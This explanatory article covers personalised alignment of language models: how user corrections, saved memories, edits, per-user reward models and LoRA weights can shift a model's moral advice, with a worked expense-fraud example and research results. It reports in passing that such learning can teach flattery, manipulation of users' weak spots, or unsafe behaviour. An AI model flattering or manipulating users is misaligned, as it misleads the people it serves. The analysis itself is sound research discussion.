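# Learning an AI system's values from individual users' corrections, and whether many corrections add up to a shared ethics

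## What is the proposal to let users teach an AI its values?

People ask large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, many questions with a moral side, such as whether to keep lending money to a brother who never repays it, or how much to tell an ageing parent about a diagnosis. A model's answers depend on how its developer trained it, and developers have mostly trained each model once, for everybody. Alignment means getting an AI system to act in line with human intentions and values. Personalised alignment would instead adapt a model's behaviour to the values of an individual user.

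The proposal, roughly, is that a developer supplies a model with some general starting behaviour and each user then corrects it. A correction can be anything a user does to show that they think an answer was wrong, such as objecting to it, editing it, giving it a low rating or typing a rule into the settings. As the corrections accumulate, the model's advice moves towards that user's moral views, so two people who ask the same question may eventually get opposite answers. This could affect many requests. Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026), in *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*, sampled 10,000 opening messages from a collection of real chatbot conversations and found a clash between values in 25 per cent of the requests for personal advice.

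Suppose three users, Ana, Ben and Carla, each ask an AI whether to report a colleague who falsified expenses. They all apply the same rule, that they should report the colleague if the fraud is serious and reporting would do more good than harm. They disagree about the facts of the case, or about how much weight those facts deserve.

| | Is the fraud serious? | Would reporting do good on balance? | Advice wanted |
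|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | Yes | Report |
| Ben | Yes | No | Do not report |
| Carla | No | Yes | Do not report |

Ana, Ben and Carla are each consistent. A model that answers "report" will satisfy Ana, but Ben and Carla will correct it for different reasons. Ben might object that a report would wreck the team and recover nothing. Carla might object that a padded taxi receipt doesn't deserve to be called fraud, even if reporting it would do some good. Under the proposal, Ben's and Carla's models should each learn from their user's correction, and Ana's should stay the same.

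### How a model comes to behave the same way for everyone

Developers first train a model to predict the next word in an enormous amount of text, much of it from the internet. OpenAI's *How should AI systems behave, and who should decide?* (2023) gives the example of completing the sentence "instead of turning left, she turned". At this stage the model has absorbed a vast range of moral views and has no settled way of answering a moral question. Developers then narrow its behaviour through fine-tuning, usually with preference training, which adjusts the model to produce the answers people choose over others. The best-known form of preference training is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) traces the standard method to InstructGPT, a model OpenAI built in 2022.

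*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) divides the method into three steps, which developers repeat. First, they collect comparisons. The model writes two answers to the same question, and an annotator, usually a paid worker, picks the better one.

Next they train a reward model, a separate model that gives any possible answer a score. It needs some assumption about how scores relate to choices, and the common one, as *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains, is the Bradley–Terry model, an old statistical method for turning pairwise contests into a ranking. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers, then

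P(A chosen over B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)).

Annotators are expected to split evenly between two answers with equal scores. If one answer scores a point higher, they are expected to choose it about 73 per cent of the time. Training adjusts the scores so that the predicted choices match the real ones as closely as possible.

In the last step, the main model writes many answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning (training by reward) makes high-scoring answers more probable and low-scoring ones less so. Developers usually add a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. Some newer methods, which the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) groups under direct preference optimisation and its relatives, learn directly from people's choices between answers, without a separate reward model.

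The formula has no term for the person making the choice. Suppose three annotators compare "report" with "do not report". Ana picks "report", while Ben and Carla pick "do not report". The best-fitting scores then put "do not report" about 0.69 ahead, which predicts that it wins two times in three. Reinforcement learning pushes the main model towards that answer for every user, including Ana. The difference between Ben's reasons and Carla's is also lost, because the data records only which answer each of them chose.

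The annotators are rarely the users. Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*, point out that annotators' judgments supply the "human preferences" in the training data, while managers or paying clients often decide which values take priority. Most end users have little say in either the judgments or the priorities.

### Where the idea came from

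The idea of giving users that say is older than chatbots. The "ethics bot", proposed in 2016, responded to concern about driverless cars and other machines that make decisions their programmers did not foresee. The law could govern some of a car's behavior, such as its speed. For the rest, a community standard looked unworkable, because communities disagree and poll results change with the wording of the question. Asking owners to choose their own moral settings looked no better, because people quickly tire of such choices. The bot would instead infer a person's values from their behavior. If someone buys recycled paper, drives a Prius and gives to an environmental charity, the bot would infer that she cares about the environment, and would have her car buy cleaner fuel and run the air conditioning only when it is very hot. The bot would give more weight to what people do than to what they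 say they believe, since a man who says he attends church regularly may actually play golf during services.

The closest thing to a working example was Nest's thermostat, which observed a household for about a week and then kept the house at the temperature the residents seemed to like. People were happy for it to learn their preferences, but when it changed the temperature by up to two degrees from what they preferred to save energy, many rejected the changes.

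OpenAI brought the idea to language models in February 2023, eleven weeks after it released ChatGPT. Users had complained of political bias and of answers they found offensive. Under the heading "Define your AI's values, within broad bounds", OpenAI said that each user should be able to customise the system within limits set by society, even if other people, including OpenAI's own staff, strongly disagreed with the results. It added that making all these decisions alone, or building one monolithic system, would break its Charter's promise to avoid an undue concentration of power. But it also warned that taking customisation to the extreme would permit malicious uses and produce "sycophantic AIs that mindlessly amplify people's existing beliefs". It planned for decisions about the default behaviour and the hard limits to be made collectively, with as many perspectives as it could include.

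The features that followed were more modest. By January 2025 users could tell ChatGPT which traits to have and which rules to follow, and OpenAI's *The power of personalized AI* (2025) said that one person's version might respond very differently from another's "by design". Axios' *OpenAI says ChatGPT is now smarter, warmer* (2025) reported that in November the company added several preset personalities, including friendly, professional and candid ones, to a range that already had a cynical one. Fidji Simo, writing as OpenAI's head of applications in *Moving beyond one-size-fits-all*, said that these changed the style of the responses but not the model's capabilities. She also thought that a chatbot that only told people what they wanted to hear would do them no good, and compared it to a husband whose traits she could edit until he always agreed with her. A user can still type a moral rule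 into the settings, and the model may well follow it, but most of what OpenAI describes concerns the model's manner rather than its views on moral questions such as expense fraud.

### Fit, coherence and soundness

Discussions of the proposal tend to conflate three claims. Fit is the claim that a model can come to match one person's values, so that after enough corrections Ana's model gives the same advice she would. Coherence is the claim that many people's lessons can be combined into a single set of views without contradictions or circular rankings. The expense case already seems to be a problem for this claim, because two of the three people think the fraud is serious and two think reporting it would do good, yet two want the advice to be "do not report". Soundness is the claim that a coherent result is also morally right, or at least well justified. If Ana and Ben both came to share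 Carla's opinion that the fraud was trivial, all three would agree, but they might all be wrong.

Evidence for one of these claims can easily be mistaken for evidence for another. An AI can fit its owner's record perfectly without being ethically sound. If that record showed only self-interest, the 2016 ethics bot would have shopped for the lowest price and the best quality and ignored whether the seller underpaid its workers. Gabriel (2020) made a similar distinction in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* between AI that aligns with revealed preferences, which people show in their choices, and AI that aligns with ideal preferences, interests or values.

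Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, did not separate these three aims in an interview on *The Tucker Carlson Show* in September 2025. Fortune (2025) quoted him as wanting ChatGPT to reflect a "weighted average of humanity's moral view". In the transcript published by The Singju Post (2025), he tries "collective moral view" first and hesitates over the word "average". He also commits to fit, promising users a great deal of customisation within absolute limits and saying that the AI should not tell a user whose considered belief is hostile to gay people that he is immoral. A collective moral view of the whole user base, however, needs coherence. When Carlson asked how the company had decided whose morality was better, Altman said that it had consulted hundreds of moral philosophers, which suggests that an accurate average was not all that mattered. He may hold all three aims without contradiction,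 with the average supplying only the default for users who have said nothing, but success at one would tell us little about the others.

### Three forms of pluralism

Pluralistic alignment is the wider project of designing AI systems to serve or represent people who hold different values. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) gives three definitions of what a pluralistic model might do, and most later work uses its vocabulary.

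An Overton-pluralistic model sets out every reasonable answer to a question in its response. The name comes from the "Overton window", the range of opinions that the public treats as acceptable at a given time. An answer counts as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if a significant part of the population would agree with it. Asked about the expenses, the model would give Ana's case for reporting and both cases against. Somebody has to decide which answers count as reasonable, and a bad decision can give a fringe view the same standing as a well-supported one.

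A steerably pluralistic model takes a question and an attribute, such as a culture, a school of philosophy or a value, and gives a response that faithfully reflects that attribute. If told to put loyalty to colleagues first, it would presumably advise against reporting a colleague. Somebody has to decide which attributes to allow, and a broad one ("answer as a Catholic would") can lead to stereotyped answers.

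A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as some reference population gives it. If the population were our three users, it would answer "do not report" two times in three, regardless of who was asking. This suits a researcher simulating a survey, but it makes for strange advice, and the model would give a harmful opinion as often as people in the population hold it. It is also unclear which population a product with users all over the world should match.

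Personalised alignment belongs with the steerable form, since it fits the definition if the attribute a is whatever the system has learned about Ana. Sorensen and colleagues name customisation as an important application. One reason to steer by the person rather than the group, according to Poole and Jahanbakhsh, is that adapting a model to a user's age, party or ethnicity means assuming that people in the group think alike.

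*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026), a survey of 70 works, classifies this differently, treating individual personalisation as a neighbouring field to pluralism. It illustrates the three forms of pluralism with the question of whether a city should expand its car-free streets. A model might list the defensible positions, argue from the needs of people with limited mobility, or reproduce a 50/30/20 split in opinion, and each would need its own test. Predicting what one resident thinks would pass none of the tests that concern the city as a whole. A model can also match the overall average while being wrong about the people in it. In another of the survey's examples, members of one group choose an option with probability 0.8 and members of an equally large group with probability 0.2. A model that swaps the two groups still matches the overall average of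 0.5 but is wrong about both. The label matters little, but the reasoning behind it matters because it implies that a thousand well-fitted personal models are evidence about a thousand people individually, rather than as a group.

### The argument for personal over aggregated preferences

Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, argues that developers should stop training for the "average user", who matches no real person. Her central example is a group of annotators of whom 60 per cent prefer direct answers and 40 per cent prefer careful caveats. Training on their combined choices produces a model that favours directness and suits the other 40 per cent badly. The mismatch grows across traits, since the same person may be in the minority on formality, detail and style. If opinion split 60/40 on each of those three traits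 and the splits were independent, only about 22 per cent of people would be in the majority on all of them. She adds that annotators are unrepresentative of users, since a few thousand mostly English-speaking, Western and educated people stand in for billions.

She overstates one technical complaint when she says that a reward model trained on combined choices cannot distinguish cases where all annotators agree from cases where they split evenly. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, unanimity produces a wide gap between the scores and an even split produces none. But the model cannot distinguish an even split where half the annotators feel strongly each way from one where nobody much cares, which is still a serious defect for moral questions.

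She also appeals to Arrow's theorem, a proof from 1950 that no method of combining people's rankings can meet all of a short list of reasonable conditions. She concedes that its formal conditions "do not transfer directly" to preference training, because Arrow dealt with rankings of separate options and preference training fits continuous scores to uncertain choices. She still makes the weaker claim that no way of combining different people's preferences is neutral between values, which is plausible even without Arrow's theorem. But this claim does not support her conclusion about "the impossibility of principled preference aggregation", because a method can reflect a choice of values and still be principled. Personal models also reflect such choices, since someone has to decide which corrections a model may follow.

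Gârbacea reports that personalised models beat ordinary ones by 15 to 30 per cent on LaMP, a set of tests in which a model adapts its output to a particular user, for example by writing a headline in an author's style. These results show that adaptation works for writing, but they give very little evidence about moral advice.

Several of the objections she answers are practical. One is that current models already satisfy hundreds of millions of people. She replies that these users have nothing better to compare the models with, and that general satisfaction can hide a badly served minority. In response to concerns about cost, she points to S-LoRA, a system that runs thousands of small add-on modules for a model on a single graphics processor. Some critics think people's preferences change too much to learn from. She answers that a liking for a certain style stays fairly steady while a sense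 of urgency rightly comes and goes, and that a good system would treat the two differently. Others want developers to improve raw ability first, and she replies that a model that misjudges a user's expertise has already failed that user.

Two further objections are harder to answer. The first is that if every user's model behaves differently, outsiders may be unable to audit the models or hold anyone to a shared standard. Her reply is "bounded personalization", in which rules on safety and accuracy apply to every user. The second is that a system that knows a person's values and weak spots is well placed to manipulate that person. She accepts this but argues that fitting everybody to the majority's preferences also manipulates people, by making them more alike. In one study she cites, prolonged use of language models raised the number of essays that stayed neutral on contested questions by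 nearly 70 per cent. That finding, if it holds up, shows a drawback of uniform models but doesn't make personalised ones any safer.

Her own rules about when to personalise narrow the proposal a good deal. She considers it clearly appropriate to personalise tone, length, format and technical level, but factual accuracy and anything that could harm third parties must stay the same for all users. She would allow personalisation on value-laden topics only with transparency, user control and safeguards against reinforcing harmful patterns. These rules rest on a distinction between behaviour that mainly affects the user and behaviour that affects others. The same distinction supports her claim that personalisation helps people in the minority without making the majority worse off. That claim is easy to believe for tone and length, but harder to believe for the expense question, where the advice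 also affects other people. The decision is a matter for Ana's own conscience, but her colleague may lose his job over the advice she gets, and if Ben's model tells him to keep quiet, their employer goes on paying.

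## How does a user's correction change what the model does?

When Carla objects to the advice to report her colleague, the model often changes its answer at once, because it writes each reply by continuing the whole conversation so far, which now includes her objection. Researchers call this in-context learning. It doesn't change the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts, and its effect ends with the chat. If Carla asks a similar question in a new chat, she may well get the advice she rejected.

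To make the correction last, the system has to store something. It can keep a note about Carla and add it to the prompt, the text the model receives before it answers. It can compare its drafts with her edited versions and record what she seems to prefer. A developer can also train a reward model or a small set of extra weights for her alone, or use her correction to adjust the weights all users share. Each method requires a guess about what the correction meant, because Carla rejected one piece of advice and the system has to advise her on other cases.

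### What a correction reveals about a user's values

The formal way to make that guess is to treat a correction as evidence about values that the system cannot observe. It assumes that users are more likely to choose the answers their values favour, though they sometimes misread, hurry or press the wrong button. The system starts with several candidate descriptions of the user's values and a probability for each, and updates the probabilities by Bayes' rule whenever the user responds. If v is one candidate and c is what the user did, then

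P(v | c) = P(c | v) × P(v) / P(c).

P(v) is the probability of v before the response, and P(c | v) is the chance that someone with values v would give that response. P(c) is the average of P(c | v) over all the candidates, weighted by P(v). The Bradley–Terry formula can supply P(c | v) if its scores depend on v. For instance, if "do not report" scores 2.2 points higher than "report" under Carla's values, she has about a 90% chance of choosing "do not report".

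Suppose the system has two explanations for Carla's behaviour, "never report colleagues" and "report only serious wrongs", and initially gives each a 50 per cent probability. She first rejects advice to report the petty fraud. Later she accepts advice to report a dangerous fraud, such as a colleague forging a safety certificate.

| | "Never report colleagues" | "Report only serious wrongs" |
|---|---|---|
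| Starting probability | 50% | 50% |
| Chance that she rejects advice to report the petty fraud | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Probability after she rejects it | 53% | 47% |
| Chance that she accepts advice to report the dangerous fraud | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Probability after she accepts it | 11% | 89% |

One correction rarely shows which principle lies behind it. Carla would probably have rejected the advice under either explanation, so the rejection barely changes the estimate. The acceptance changes it a lot because it is nine times as likely under one explanation as under the other.

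Further corrections of the same kind may not help either. If Carla rejected advice to report ten petty frauds, and the system counted each rejection as independent evidence, the probability it gave to "never report colleagues" would rise to 76 per cent, even if she didn't believe that. If she then accepted advice to report one dangerous fraud, the probability would fall to about 27 per cent. So the system would do better to ask Carla about a case on which the two explanations disagree than to wait for her to correct it on another petty fraud. Her own words could also settle which explanation is right. A low rating records only that she disliked the advice, but a remark that a padded receipt doesn't deserve to be called fraud is much more likely to come from someone who cares how serious the wrong is.

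The result depends on which candidate explanations are on the list. Carla might have rejected the advice because it sounded preachy, or because she is afraid of this particular colleague. If neither possibility is on the list, Bayes' rule still divides all the probability between the two explanations that are, and one of them can end up with almost all of it. The chances in the table are also assumptions, and nobody knows the true ones for a real user. Practical systems mostly don't use an explicit list. They use a language model to generate a best guess about the user, or adjust the model's weights through training, and these methods tend to discard the uncertainty.

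### Notes kept in memory

The simplest lasting change is a saved note about the user. In the 2024 version of ChatGPT's memory, the model could call an internal tool during a conversation to save a sentence about the user, and the system supplied that sentence to the model in later conversations. The weights stayed the same, so a note affected only the user it described, and that user could delete it. Carla's note might be "User does not report colleagues" or "User considers small expense fraud trivial". After one correction, the first note is barely more likely to be true than false, but the model would receive it in later conversations as a plain fact.

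Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, examined whether users or the chatbot initiate these notes, called memories. They analysed the histories of 80 regular ChatGPT users, mostly in Europe and the United States, who had obtained their data under European privacy law and donated it to research. The histories contained 2,050 memories, belonging to 65 of the users. Only 84, about 4 per cent, followed a message with a phrase such as "remember", "store" or "add to memory". The chatbot created the other 96 per cent without an explicit request.

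That figure depends on a keyword search, which would miss requests worded in other ways. But Zaman and Hoque (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, got almost the same result from a larger sample and a broader search. They looked at 7,051 memories from 766 users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. Their search included trigger phrases in Portuguese, Hindi and Urdu, and allowed for misspellings. They found no request behind 95.4 per cent of the memories. OpenAI had told users that ChatGPT might save useful details without a request, but users could still miss individual notes. When Zaman and Hoque tried the feature themselves, the "memory updated" notice did not always appear, so Carla may not know that there is a note to correct.

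Few of the chatbot's memories seem to have concerned morals, and far more recorded what people wanted. Dash and colleagues had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, sort the memories by the mental states they described, and it found at least one such state in 52 per cent of them. Among those, 73 per cent recorded desires, which include wishes, preferences and goals. Only 11 per cent, or about 6 per cent of all the memories, recorded beliefs, the category that includes a person's values.

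Most of the notes were faithful to what users had typed. GPT-4o, acting as a judge with access to each user's history, rated 77 per cent of them as stated or paraphrased by the user and 14 per cent as logical inferences. It found weak or no support for the other 9 per cent, though some of those may have come from uploaded files that the judge did not see. One weakly supported note was "User likes Nirvana", which ChatGPT had saved after a request for bands like Nirvana. The guess is reasonable, but the user might have been choosing a present for someone else. Saving "User does not report colleagues" would similarly mean inferring a lasting trait from a single request.

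Notes can also make passing circumstances look permanent. Zaman and Hoque, who were mainly interested in health, found that temporary complaints became lasting descriptions of the user. An angry remark about one manager could presumably become a general view about loyalty at work.

Both studies examined the older saved notes. OpenAI's *Dreaming*, published in 2026, describes a newer system in which a background process reads across many conversations and synthesises what ChatGPT remembers. OpenAI wants it to carry useful context forward, follow preferences the user has stated (such as being vegetarian) and keep the information current. Because the synthesis happens in the background, it matters less who asks for a particular memory. Users also get a better view of the result. According to Engadget's *ChatGPT's memory is getting better, especially if you're on the free tier*, they can read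 a summary of what ChatGPT has learned about them, change it, and see which information it used to personalise an answer. If Carla found "does not report colleagues" in her summary, she could replace it with the rule she actually holds, which would give the system more information than rejecting its answers could.

### A written preference inferred from edits

An edit contains more information than a rejection because it includes the answer the user wanted. *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits* (Gao, Taymanov and colleagues, 2024) describes an early system based on this idea. The model drafts a text and the user edits it. If the edits are more than trivial, the system prompts the model to describe in words the preference that would best explain them, for example "bullet points, brief". It stores this description with a numerical representation of the document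 the user was working on. When a new document arrives, the system finds the most similar earlier ones, merges their descriptions and adds the result to the prompt, without changing the model's weights.

Gao and colleagues tested the system over 200 rounds on each of two tasks, summarising documents and writing emails from notes. GPT-4 played the user and edited each draft to fit a hidden preference, which depended on the type of document. For example, summaries of news articles had to suit young children, while summaries of Wikipedia pages had to be brief bullet points. Compared with a model that learned nothing, the best versions reduced total editing by 31 per cent for summaries and 73 per cent for emails. On summaries, the best version still needed about five times as much editing as a model that was given the true preference.

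Two of the details bear on moral corrections. The first is that a correct lesson from one type of document did harm when the system applied it to others. Gao and colleagues also tried inferring a single preference for all documents, and summaries then needed 20 to 35 per cent more editing than with no learning. Carla's leniency about taxi receipts could do similar harm if the system applied it to forged safety certificates.

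Second, behaviour can improve while the system's explanation of the user's preference stays wrong. On emails, the version that saved the most editing wrote a description closest to the right preference in only 36 per cent of rounds. Guessing among the four types of email would have scored 25 per cent. The measure is somewhat harsh, since two of the four hidden preferences were similar, both asking for a casual or conversational tone. Still, fewer edits are weak evidence that a system has identified what the user cares about.

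There is little evidence from people. Three people edited a sample of the summaries and left 60 per cent of the system's summaries unchanged, compared with 77 per cent of those from the model that was given the preference. But they were following a preference the researchers had assigned them, so the test doesn't show how well the system would learn a preference of their own.

Gao and colleagues gave three reasons for not changing the weights. Training a model for each of millions of users would be expensive. It could also invalidate the developer's pre-release safety tests, which were run on the original model. And a user can read and correct a written description, which is impossible with a change to the weights.

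### A reward model or extra weights for each user

Other methods use training. A personal version of the Bradley–Terry formula replaces r(A), the single score for everybody, with r(A, u), which also depends on the user u. "Report" can then score high for Ana and low for Carla. A developer could in principle fit a separate reward model to each person's choices, but each person makes few choices, and much of what makes an answer good is the same for everyone. It is more efficient to train one reward model that also receives information about the user.

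Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, tried this at Meta with WildChat, a collection of more than a million real conversations with ChatGPT. A language model first summarised each user's past conversations as a "persona", such as someone who likes statistics and concrete evidence. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, then wrote 64 answers to each request, and an existing reward model scored them, taking the persona into account. The researchers used direct preference optimisation to train Llama to favour the highest-scoring answer over the lowest-scoring one for someone with that persona.

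Jin and colleagues tested the result on the last five conversations of 100 users, which they had held back. OpenAI's o3 model judged whether the new answers or ChatGPT's original ones suited the user better. It preferred Llama's answers in 38 per cent of comparisons before training and in 40 per cent when the prompt also included a persona. A written description therefore did very little for a small model that had not been trained to use one, although a stronger model might make better use of it. Training with persona-based scores raised the figure to 62 per cent, while the same training with scores that ignored the persona raised it to 54 per cent. Personal rewards thus added to the general improvement from training, but giving the trained model a persona made it slightly worse at following instructions.

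Ten people also judged sampled answers and preferred the trained model to the original Llama 74 per cent of the time. These judges were recruits rather than the original users, so they could only estimate what those users would have preferred. The personas also dealt far more with the style of answers than with morals. Jin and colleagues examined some of the most common preferences among 5,000 users, which concerned how expert, detailed, formal and structured they wanted answers to be.

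The alternative is to give each user some extra weights, usually with a technique called LoRA (low-rank adaptation). A language model consists largely of big tables of numbers called matrices. LoRA adds to a matrix W the product of two much thinner matrices, B and A, so that the model computes with W + BA. Only B and A change in training. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. If B has eight columns and A has eight rows, together they hold about 65,000, or 0.4 per cent as many. A company could train one such add-on on Carla's corrections and another on Ben's, and load the right one when either of them logs in. Removing the add-on restores the original model exactly. But Carla can't read her add-on, so if it has learned "never report colleagues", she will find out only from the advice she gets.

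### A change to the weights everyone shares

A correction can also change the model that all users share. In a second experiment, Jin and colleagues trained a model using what people typed after an unsatisfactory answer. In about 27 per cent of user messages in WildChat, the user tried again and gave some feedback, such as a request for more detail. The model rewrote its earlier answer using that feedback, and the researchers trained it to prefer the rewrite to the original. The resulting model also won 62 per cent of the comparisons on personal fit when it had a persona in its prompt. It learned more from 1,268 users who each contributed a little than from the same amount of data from ten users.

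Only about 1 per cent of the messages expressed praise. This is a problem for the Bayesian account, because the informative event in Carla's case was that she accepted the advice. A user who gets good advice about a dangerous fraud may close the window without commenting, and a method that learns from complaints would miss the evidence that the user does report serious wrongs.

The method also depended heavily on filtering. Jin and colleagues used reward models to remove poor data, including any rewrite that scored lower than the answer it replaced. Their overall measure of user satisfaction rose by about 23 points with the filters and 2.5 points without them. They count feedback "misaligned with common expectations" as noise. This is sensible when a user demands something incoherent, but on moral questions such a filter might discard the unusual views that personalised alignment is supposed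 to preserve.

Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, needed neither rewrites nor a reward model. Their method, self-distillation, uses the model's ability to understand a complaint once it has seen one. After the user replies, the system goes back to the model's answer and computes the probability of each word twice, once from the original conversation and once with the user's reply added to the prompt. The learning signal for a word is

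log P(word | conversation, reply) − log P(word | conversation).

If a word had a probability of 0.4 before the reply and 0.1 after it, the signal is about −1.4, and training makes the word less likely. Words that become more probable get a positive signal. In one example, a user asks for a plain yes or no on whether water is wet, the model adds an explanation, and the user complains. Training then makes the explanation less likely the next time someone asks for a plain yes or no.

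Kleine Buening and colleagues connect this to hidden values with a short proposition. Let x be the conversation, y the answer, o the user's reply and r(x, y) the value that the user privately places on the answer. Under idealised assumptions about how users reply and how the model takes in what they write,

log [P(y | x, o) / P(y | x)] = r(x, y) − log Z(x, y),

where Z is a normalising term. Training on the signal would then amount to increasing the user's hidden reward, even though nobody has measured it. In practice a great deal depends on whether the model understands the reply. If it told Carla to "report the fraud" and she answered that a padded taxi receipt isn't fraud, the second calculation might lower the probability of "fraud", of "report", or of both. These are different lessons, and the method has no separate step for checking which one she meant.

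Training on real conversations produced modest gains. Kleine Buening and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on 14,000 conversations selected because they contained feedback. Its score on IFEval, which tests instruction following, rose from 83.9 to 85.0, and its win rate on AlpacaEval, which tests general helpfulness, rose from 49.3 to 51.9. Training on random conversations produced smaller improvements and slightly reduced performance on hard math and coding problems.

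The results for individual users were more striking, but the users were simulated. One, played by a language model, wanted concise, casual summaries suitable for beginners. After 50 interactions, a model trained on this user's replies beat its original version in more than 85 per cent of comparisons, and after 200 in more than 95 per cent. It did at least as well as a model with the full list of preferences in its prompt. When the simulated user switched to the opposite preferences after 250 interactions, the model adapted to them. This shows that replies alone can quickly change a model's style, but not that Carla's replies would teach it her views on fraud. A preference for short summaries applies to every summary, so the model gets new evidence of it each time.

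A model that learns this quickly can also learn the wrong things. Kleine Buening and colleagues warn that their method does not by itself distinguish harmless feedback from attempts to push the model towards unsafe behaviour. Rewarding a model for whatever pleases people can also teach it to flatter them. If each user has separate weights, most of the damage stays in one user's model, but if users share weights, Carla's corrections change the advice that Ana gets, and both users' corrections have to be pooled.

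### Whether a new moral judgment survives rewording

In *CounterMoral*, Ripa and Davies (2026) tested several of these routes on moral judgments. They used GPT-4 to write over 1,200 short statements in the style of four ethical theories: deontology, which judges acts by rules; utilitarianism, which judges them by their effects on well-being; virtue ethics; and care ethics. Each statement links an action to a judgment and is paired with an unusual replacement judgment. For instance, "cheating on an exam" normally illustrates "dishonesty", and the edit changes this to "creativity". The replacements are deliberately odd because the technique would have nothing to change if the model already agreed with them.

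They then checked whether the model produced the new judgment for the original sentence and for rewordings of the action ("bending the rules during an exam") and of the verb. The table gives average scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, for GPT2-XL, a 2019 model.

| Technique | What changes | Original sentence | Action reworded | Verb reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning of one layer | The model's own weights | 0.63 | 0.16 | 0.18 |
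| ROME | The model's own weights, by a targeted edit | 1.00 | 0.27 | 0.79 |
| LoRA | A small set of extra weights | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| SERAC | A second model that takes over on matching questions | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| IKE | Examples placed in the prompt | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.57 |

Nearly every technique could change the answer to the original sentence, but some changed little else. ROME, a method developed for editing facts, scored 1.00 on the original sentences and 0.27 when the action was described in other words. Ripa and Davies attribute the drop to their having tied each edit to the exact phrase for the action. In Carla's case, such an edit might make the model judge "padding a taxi receipt" leniently while it still judges "overstating a cab fare" harshly.

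LoRA did best overall. Ripa and Davies suggest that moral judgments may be spread more widely through a model's weights than facts are, which would make them harder to change with a local edit. The results fit that idea but don't establish it, because ROME's poor score already has a simpler explanation and the experiment had no matching test on facts. The weak result for fine-tuning is also little evidence about fine-tuning in general, because that baseline changed only one layer of the model and LoRA is itself a form of fine-tuning.

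The edits appeared to have almost no effect on similar actions where the old judgment should still hold. Ripa and Davies are rightly cautious about this result. They measured the change in the probability of particular words, and an improbable word can become several times more likely while its probability rises by less than 0.01. The main experiments also used a very old model that only had to finish a sentence, which is very different from advising someone about a colleague.

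Even the rewording tests cover only one action at a time. A model that passed them would treat padded taxi receipts consistently, but it might still give Carla the wrong advice about an inflated hotel bill or a forged certificate. Ripa and Davies also supplied the new judgment themselves, in a single word, whereas a system learning from Carla would have to work out her judgment from what she rejected.

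## How accurately can a model represent one person's values?

A system could learn what Carla values and still give her advice that doesn't reflect it. Poole and Jahanbakhsh tested only the advice. They took people's values from a questionnaire, so the model didn't have to infer them from corrections, and measured how closely its advice matched those values.

### A profile of 19 values

The questionnaire comes from the work of the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, whose theory divides human motivation into 19 basic values. Some sound moral, such as caring, dependability, tolerance and concern for people everywhere. Others, such as hedonism, stimulation, dominance and "face" (keeping up one's public image), are more about what drives a person than about right and wrong. Schwartz arranges the values in a circle, with compatible ones side by side and conflicting ones further apart, and sorts them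 into four groups: openness to change, self-enhancement, conservation and self-transcendence.

Respondents read 57 short descriptions of people and rate from 1 to 6 how similar each person is to themselves. Each description represents one value. Researchers average the ratings for each value, then subtract the respondent's average across all the values. A positive score means the value matters more to this person than their values do on average. The profile therefore shows a person's priorities among values, but not how strongly they hold their values overall.

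Poole and Jahanbakhsh had profiles from a nationally representative sample of 959 Americans. They picked 152 of these, eight for each value, chosen to differ as much as possible. This gives the test a wide range of users, but its averages don't describe a typical American.

### From the profile to the advice

Few questions involve all 19 values, so the system first chooses two. A language model gives each value v a relevance score r of 0, 0.5 or 1 for the question. The system multiplies this by the person's own score for the value, u,

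s(v) = u(v) × r(v),

and keeps the two values with the highest results. With some invented scores for Carla, the expense question might look like this:

| Value | Carla's score | Relevance | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stimulation | 1.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Dependability | 1.2 | 1 | 1.2 |
| Caring | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.45 |
| Interpersonal conformity (not upsetting people) | 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Rule conformity | −0.8 | 1 | −0.8 |

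The system would choose dependability and interpersonal conformity. It would ignore stimulation, Carla's highest value, because excitement has no bearing on expense fraud, and it would mark rule conformity as something to play down. The relevance scores are the same for every user. Poole and Jahanbakhsh concede that one situation can raise different values for different people, and Carla may well not see a padded taxi receipt as a question about rules.

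They then tried three ways of steering the model, Llama 3.1 8B, towards the two chosen values. The simplest puts those values and their definitions in the prompt, together with up to two relevant values that the user ranks low.

Activation steering changes the model's internal numbers, its activations, while it writes. The researchers ran the model on pairs of short answers, one expressing a value such as achievement and one not, and worked out the main direction in which the activations differed. Call that direction v. When a user's profile calls for two values, the system adds both directions to the activations h in the model's middle layers:

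h → h + α(v₁ + v₂),

where α sets the strength of the push.

The last method uses LoRA, the small sets of extra weights described earlier. The researchers trained one set for each of the 19 values, using about 137 pairs of answers each, and the system loads the two sets relevant to a question. Because the sets are trained for values rather than users, a new user has to fill in a questionnaire, but the system needs no extra training for that user.

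Language models wrote 1,501 first-person scenarios in which two values conflict and both sides are defensible. Real requests would have been hard to use because, in the sample of 10,000 real opening messages, only 92 asked for personal advice and only 23 of those involved a conflict of values. Most of the scenarios were used for training, and the main scores come from 132 that the researchers kept for the final test. The model answered each of these 132 for each of the 152 profiles, for a total of 20,064 answers per method.

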